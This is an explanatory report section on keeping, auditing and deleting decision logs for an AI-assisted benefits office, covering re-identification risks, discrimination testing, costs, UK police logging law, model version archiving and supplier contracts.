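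**Scheduled deletion** gives the strongest protection of the four, because nobody can leak, misuse or demand data that no longer exist. It is also the only one that permanently destroys evidence. It works only if it covers backups, spreadsheets and emailed extracts, which is why the German insurer's rules dealt with printouts.

Readers can learn almost everything about one person from a published total for a small team, but very little from an office-wide count of 300 overrides.

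### How a team total can identify one person

Suppose three of the caseworkers form a team, and the office publishes the team's total of 45 overrides for the year. The first caseworker knows that she made 20. The second knows that he made 22. If they compare notes over coffee, they can work out their colleague's figure:

**45 − 20 − 22 = 3**

Both of them now know, without having seen the log, that the third caseworker, who decided about 500 claims, almost never disagreed with the model.

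Adding detail makes the problem worse. If the report also gave the team's lowest and highest figures, 3 and 22, any reader could calculate that the remaining figure was 20. The German insurer's group reports showed minimum and maximum values as a form of anonymous reporting.

Rounding helps only a little. If the office rounded the total to the nearest five, "45" could mean 43 to 47, and the two colleagues would still know that the third made between one and five overrides. Leaving the team out of the report doesn't help either if the office publishes 300 overrides for everyone and 255 for the other 17 caseworkers, because subtracting one from the other gives 45.

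The better solution is to publish totals only for larger groups. With ten people in a group, two colleagues who shared their figures would learn only the total for the other eight. The office also has to avoid publishing totals for groups that differ by only one or two people. If it published a total for ten caseworkers one month, and one of them left before it published a total for the other nine the next month, readers could estimate that person's share.

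Some totals reveal facts about individuals even without any arithmetic. If a table shows that a group of ten made no overrides, readers know that each of the ten made none. Claimants face the same risk. A table showing that the office investigated both disabled claimants in a village would tell their neighbours that each had been investigated.

### Testing for discrimination after deleting the evidence

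The office needs facts such as ethnicity and disability to check whether it treats groups differently. But data minimisation seems to favour deleting these facts first, and the GDPR gives many of them extra protection. Datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hiring tool whose logs show that it rejects applicants from one area. The office can find such a pattern only if the logs still contain the applicants' locations.

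Consider the caseworkers' overrides of recommendations to investigate. If the office knew which claimants were disabled, it might find this:

| Claimants | Recommendations to investigate | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Not disabled | 1,600 | 216 | 13.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |

A gap of 7.5 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 10.5. It would not prove discrimination, because the model's recommendations might have been right more often for disabled claimants, but the office could use it to decide which cases to review. If the office deleted the disability field, only the last row of the table would remain.

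The office could instead guess the missing fact from others, such as the type of benefit a person receives. Suppose it guesses that 400 of the 2,000 claimants are disabled, and is right about 300 of them. If the errors are unrelated to caseworkers' decisions, the measured gap falls from 7.5 points to about 5, because each group now contains some people who belong in the other. Guessing also creates sensitive data about people who never provided it, and some of that data will be wrong.

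Asking a random 10% of claimants for the information would expose fewer people, but the sample would be too small for the test. It would include about 40 disabled claimants whom the model had marked "investigate" and only two or three overrides. The office could instead keep monthly counts of overrides by disability and delete the disability field, but it could then answer only the questions it had planned for.

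The law can require checks for discrimination while limiting the data available for them. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate their systems' effect on equal treatment at least every two years, but forbids them from using those systems to infer workers' ethnicity, disability or religion. A platform could ask workers to volunteer this information for a separate study, but those who suspect discrimination might be the least willing to answer. The AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems, under strict conditions. It is less clear whether that would cover unequal outcomes that come partly from caseworkers' overrides.

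If the office has a legal basis for it, the most practical arrangement is for an independent auditor to keep the sensitive facts in a separate file. The auditor would link the file to the decision records by a code and give the office only the results for large groups. Caseworkers and managers would never see the file. It would still be a list of disabled people who claim benefits, and a leak could do more harm than a leak of the override records. The office should therefore set the test date in advance, run the test, allow time for challenges to the result, and then delete the file.

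## Staff time, storage and control of the logs

Storing decision records is cheap, even with scanned documents attached. The staff time needed to write and read them costs much more. An office whose supplier hosts the model may also have to negotiate with the supplier to get its own logs.

### What the records cost the benefits office

| Item | Calculation | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records alone | 10,000 × 5 kilobytes | 50 megabytes |
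| Records with a scan attached to each | 10,000 × 50 megabytes | 500 gigabytes |
| A written reason for every override | 300 × 30 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| A written reason for a random 10% of decisions | 1,000 × 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| A written reason for every decision | 10,000 × 30 seconds | 83 hours |
| An audit of 10% of decisions | 1,000 × 10 minutes | 167 hours |

Storage depends almost entirely on the scans, since one scan is as large as the decision records for all 10,000 claims combined. But even 500 gigabytes would cost only about $10 a month, assuming a monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte. If the claim file already contains the scan, the log needs only a reference to it and a fingerprint that would reveal any change.

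The time spent writing depends on how many decisions need a reason and how long each reason takes to write. A total of 83 hours a year would take roughly four hours of each caseworker's time and, at $30 an hour, cost about $2,500. In *When AI informs the decision*, Fleming and Broaddus propose a more detailed note for prison staff, which they say should take less than two minutes. At two minutes per decision, the benefits office would need 333 hours a year.

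Auditing claims takes longer than writing reasons for decisions. The ten minutes per audited claim is a guess, and a complicated claim could easily take twice as long. The table leaves out the time needed to build the system. If a developer needed three months, or about 450 hours, to connect the model's log to the payment software, that would be more time than staff would spend in five years writing reasons for every decision.

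### Why UK police no longer have to record a justification

The UK no longer requires police to log their reasons for consulting or disclosing personal data, partly to save staff time. The Data Protection Act 2018 copied the EU's rule on police access logs. Under its original wording, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), the log had to show the justification for each consultation or disclosure, when it happened and, so far as possible, who did it. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deleted the words "justification for, and" from the rules on both consultation and disclosure. The change was in force by 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). UK police must still log the other details, and EU law still requires the justification.

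The UK technology department's impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (DSIT, 2024), bases its estimate of the saving on the 22.4 million times that staff of London's Metropolitan Police accessed four of the force's systems in 2021, scaled up to all forces.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses per year | 44.8 million | 67.3 million | 89.7 million |
| Time to record a justification | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 120 seconds |
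| Staff cost per hour | £17.22 | £28.65 | £47.56 |
| Saving per year | £8.6 million | £42.8 million | £142.1 million |

The central estimate works out at about 1.5 million hours a year. Police Professional's *New Bill will harness ‘power of data’ to cut bureaucracy* reports that the change would free "up to 1.5 million hours" of police time.

DSIT warns that the result indicates only the scale of the saving. The Metropolitan Police has about 600 automated systems and supplied one year of data for four of them. The time per justification is also uncertain. The force put it at two minutes, which the department used as its high estimate. If officers could choose a reason from a menu in five seconds, justifying the central estimate of accesses would take about 93,000 hours and cost £2.7 million. Most of the estimated saving therefore comes from the assumption that officers would type their reasons.

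Officers may never have spent some of those hours. Many older systems did not have to comply until May 2026 if upgrading them would have taken disproportionate effort. Some off-the-shelf systems had no way to record a justification at all, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023). For those systems, the change spares officers only future work.

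The government also argued that the justifications were of little use. DSIT's assessment points out that an officer who misuses a database will probably enter a false reason. The Home Office wrote that misconduct investigators rarely used the justifications, and that they were the hardest part of the log to automate. But investigators can't use justifications that a system doesn't record, so rare use is weak evidence that they were worthless.

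A false reason can also help an investigator. If an officer entered "burglary inquiry", the investigator can check whether the officer was working on a burglary that day. Without that entry, the officer can wait to hear what the investigator knows before explaining himself.

Opponents of the change feared that abuses would go undetected. Open Rights Group's *Police to get more data powers despite Sarah Everard records breach* cites police access to the files on Sarah Everard, whom a serving Metropolitan Police officer murdered in 2021. The force initially identified 104 officers and staff who might have opened the files without a legitimate policing purpose, and over two-thirds of these cases required action. Statewatch's *UK*, written about an earlier bill with the same proposal, describes a West Yorkshire officer convicted of searching police databases for people she knew. Statewatch infers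 that system logs probably helped identify her.

Both cases show why police need access logs, but they are weaker evidence for keeping the justification. Logs must still record who opened a file and when. The justification matters more when an officer had a plausible connection to the case and the dispute is about why he opened the file.

The benefits office could get most of this information without any typing. When a caseworker opens a claim from her own queue, the software can record "assigned claim" as the reason. It would ask her to type a reason only when she opens any other claim. If caseworkers opened other claims 200 times a year, the typing would take the whole office 100 minutes. The police debate is less relevant to recording reasons for decisions, because a reason for opening a file doesn't explain what the caseworker concluded from it.

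### Rerunning an old decision

A good decision record shows what the model recommended. To find out what it would have recommended with correct inputs, the office has to run the old version again. In the overpayment case described earlier, a rerun with the missing earnings included would show whether the fault in the data feed had changed the recommendation. For that, the office or its provider must have kept:

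- the model version and the software it needs to run
- the threshold and other settings
- the reference data, such as tables of rent limits and benefit rates
- the claim's full inputs

The reference data are easy to forget. Claim 28-04417 scored 0.64 in March, just above the threshold of 0.60. If the rent limits changed in April and an auditor reran the claim with the new limits, the same model might return 0.57 and recommend "pay". The auditor could wrongly suspect that someone had altered the log.

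Storing old versions costs little. If the benefits model takes up 100 megabytes and the provider updates it every month, two years of versions take up 2.4 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 24 versions need about 3.4 terabytes. Storing them would cost less than $70 a month at the same assumed price. Running old versions is harder, because a large model needs specialised computers and old software tends to stop working as the systems around it change. The office should rerun a few old claims every few months to check that its archive still works.

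The office could discard a model version once it has deleted the full inputs for the claims that version handled, because nobody can rerun a claim without them. Under the retention periods suggested earlier, the office deletes most full inputs after nine months, so it could discard a version nine months after its last use, or two years after if it keeps full inputs for a random sample that long. A legal hold on a disputed claim should cover the model version and reference data as well as the inputs.

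When an outside supplier runs the model, the office may have no copy of it to archive. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that a supplier's updates and outages can lead to inconsistent or unfair scores. It suggests version control, fallback arrangements and monitoring for unusual outputs. The office could ask for a fixed, dated version and several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it. During that time, staff could run 200 closed claims through the old and new versions and examine any claims where the recommendation changed before making the switch.

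If the office uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it can keep its own copy and avoid the risk of withdrawal. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that companies still often choose closed models, partly because these have done better in benchmark studies. The provider of a small commercial model could deposit a copy with an independent company, which would release it if the provider went bankrupt. A company that provides a large language model is unlikely to agree to that for one benefits office.

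If the old version is no longer available, the office can still read the stored recommendation and ask a caseworker to decide the claim again with the correct facts. That is often enough for an appeal, since the claimant needs a correct decision more than a repeat of the old one. But after a widespread fault, the office could find every claim with missing earnings without being able to tell which recommendations the fault had changed, so staff might have to review all those claims.

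### When the supplier holds the logs

If the provider hosts the benefits model, it holds the inputs, scores, version numbers and error messages, while the office holds the final decisions. Each must retain the logs it controls, but neither duty expressly entitles the office to a copy of the provider's logs.

A third company may be involved if the provider built its product on someone else's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, written partly by staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes how little information such a provider receives. Under the AI Act, the language model company must prepare detailed technical documentation for the authorities, but it only has to give companies that build on its model a less detailed subset, and it may withhold trade secrets. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the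 information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The article doesn't cover the provider's contract with the office.

The GDPR gives the office more leverage where the provider handles claimants' data only on the office's instructions. Their contract must allow the office to audit the provider. It must also require the provider to return or delete the personal data when the service ends, whichever the office prefers. However, this may not cover technical records that contain no personal data, such as notes on what changed between versions. The office should therefore put its needs in the contract:

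| Subject | What the contract should guarantee |
|---|---|
| Copies | A daily copy of every log entry, in a documented format and with the office's own case numbers |
| Retention | The same retention period for both organisations, and an immediate hold when the office reports an appeal |
| Versions | The exact version behind each recommendation, and 90 days' notice of any change or withdrawal |
| Incidents | Error messages and a list of all affected claims within five working days |
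| Subcontractors | The same duties for any other company that runs part of the system |
| End of contract | A complete final copy, which the office has checked, before the provider deletes anything |

The daily copy is the most valuable of these, because a right to request logs later is little use if the provider has gone bankrupt or has a fault to hide. At 50 megabytes a year, each working day's copy would be about 200 kilobytes. A small office may not be able to impose these terms on a large provider once it depends on the system, so it should include them in the tender, while providers are still competing.

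Fleming and Broaddus point out that providers' logs typically record what the tool recommended but not what the staff member considered. Even with a complete copy of the provider's log, the office still has to record what the staff member considered itself.

### Logs that nobody reads

The bank that Berg and colleagues studied had already collected the evidence of its loan officers' manipulation, but it kept the full history of ratings in a system that staff rarely used.

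Fleming and Broaddus describe a supervisor who signs off a stack of notes without reading them, then has to explain one to an auditor. They recommend reading every note in a 30-minute review each month. Their example is a 400-bed jail. Each month it admits about 30 people, and staff override the tool's risk score four to six times. The jail is a composite of several real ones, and Fleming and Broaddus run a consultancy that helps agencies document decisions, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

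At the same rate of about six minutes per note, the benefits office would need two and a half hours a month to read its 25 overrides. It would also need to read a random sample of accepted recommendations to catch caseworkers who approve everything without reading it.

A log that nobody reads routinely can still be valuable in an appeal, when somebody has a reason to read it, but it is useless for detecting patterns that no claimant can see. If the office has only 33 hours a year for auditing, it could read 200 records for ten minutes each or 1,000 for two minutes each. The smaller sample is better if two minutes is too short to open the file. Software can list the claims that caseworkers decided without opening the file, which leaves auditors more time for the rest. The office could also add a few records with known problems to the sample and count how many the auditors find.

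### Records that can be used in court

A cautious lawyer might advise the office not to record first judgements. In a lawsuit over claim 28-04417, the claimant could use the record to show that the caseworker had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. If the first judgement had not been recorded, the claimant would find it harder to prove that the software had changed the caseworker's mind.

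The evidence that organisations keep fewer records for this reason is mostly anecdotal. In Fleming and Broaddus's composite jail, two officers wrote little more than "gut feeling" in their notes. They had seen managers at another facility use a similar form to build a disciplinary case against a colleague. Their notes improved within a week, after a supervisor explained that the agency was looking for patterns and would not punish a well-reasoned override. The officers feared discipline rather than a lawsuit, but either fear can make notes vague.

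US court rules may add to the incentive. The penalties described earlier apply when an organisation loses electronic records, but generally not when it never created them. An organisation that deletes its first judgements after a lawsuit begins therefore takes a much bigger risk than one that never asked for them. A legislature that wants this evidence has to require organisations to collect it.

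Fleming and Broaddus reply that records protect staff too. They say that good explanations make a series of overrides look like sound judgement rather than inconsistency, and that a history of routine reviews is more convincing than a single review from the week after a lawsuit. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but the litigation against Cigna gives it some independent support. Cigna has had to hand over nearly 2.1 million pages, but its records of denial letters also helped it defeat three patients' claims about PxDx.

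The law can also protect an organisation's review of its mistakes without hiding the original records. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the patient's medical record. A similar law for public offices could keep an auditor's frank comments on C-14's work confidential, while the claimant could still obtain the record of claim 28-04417.
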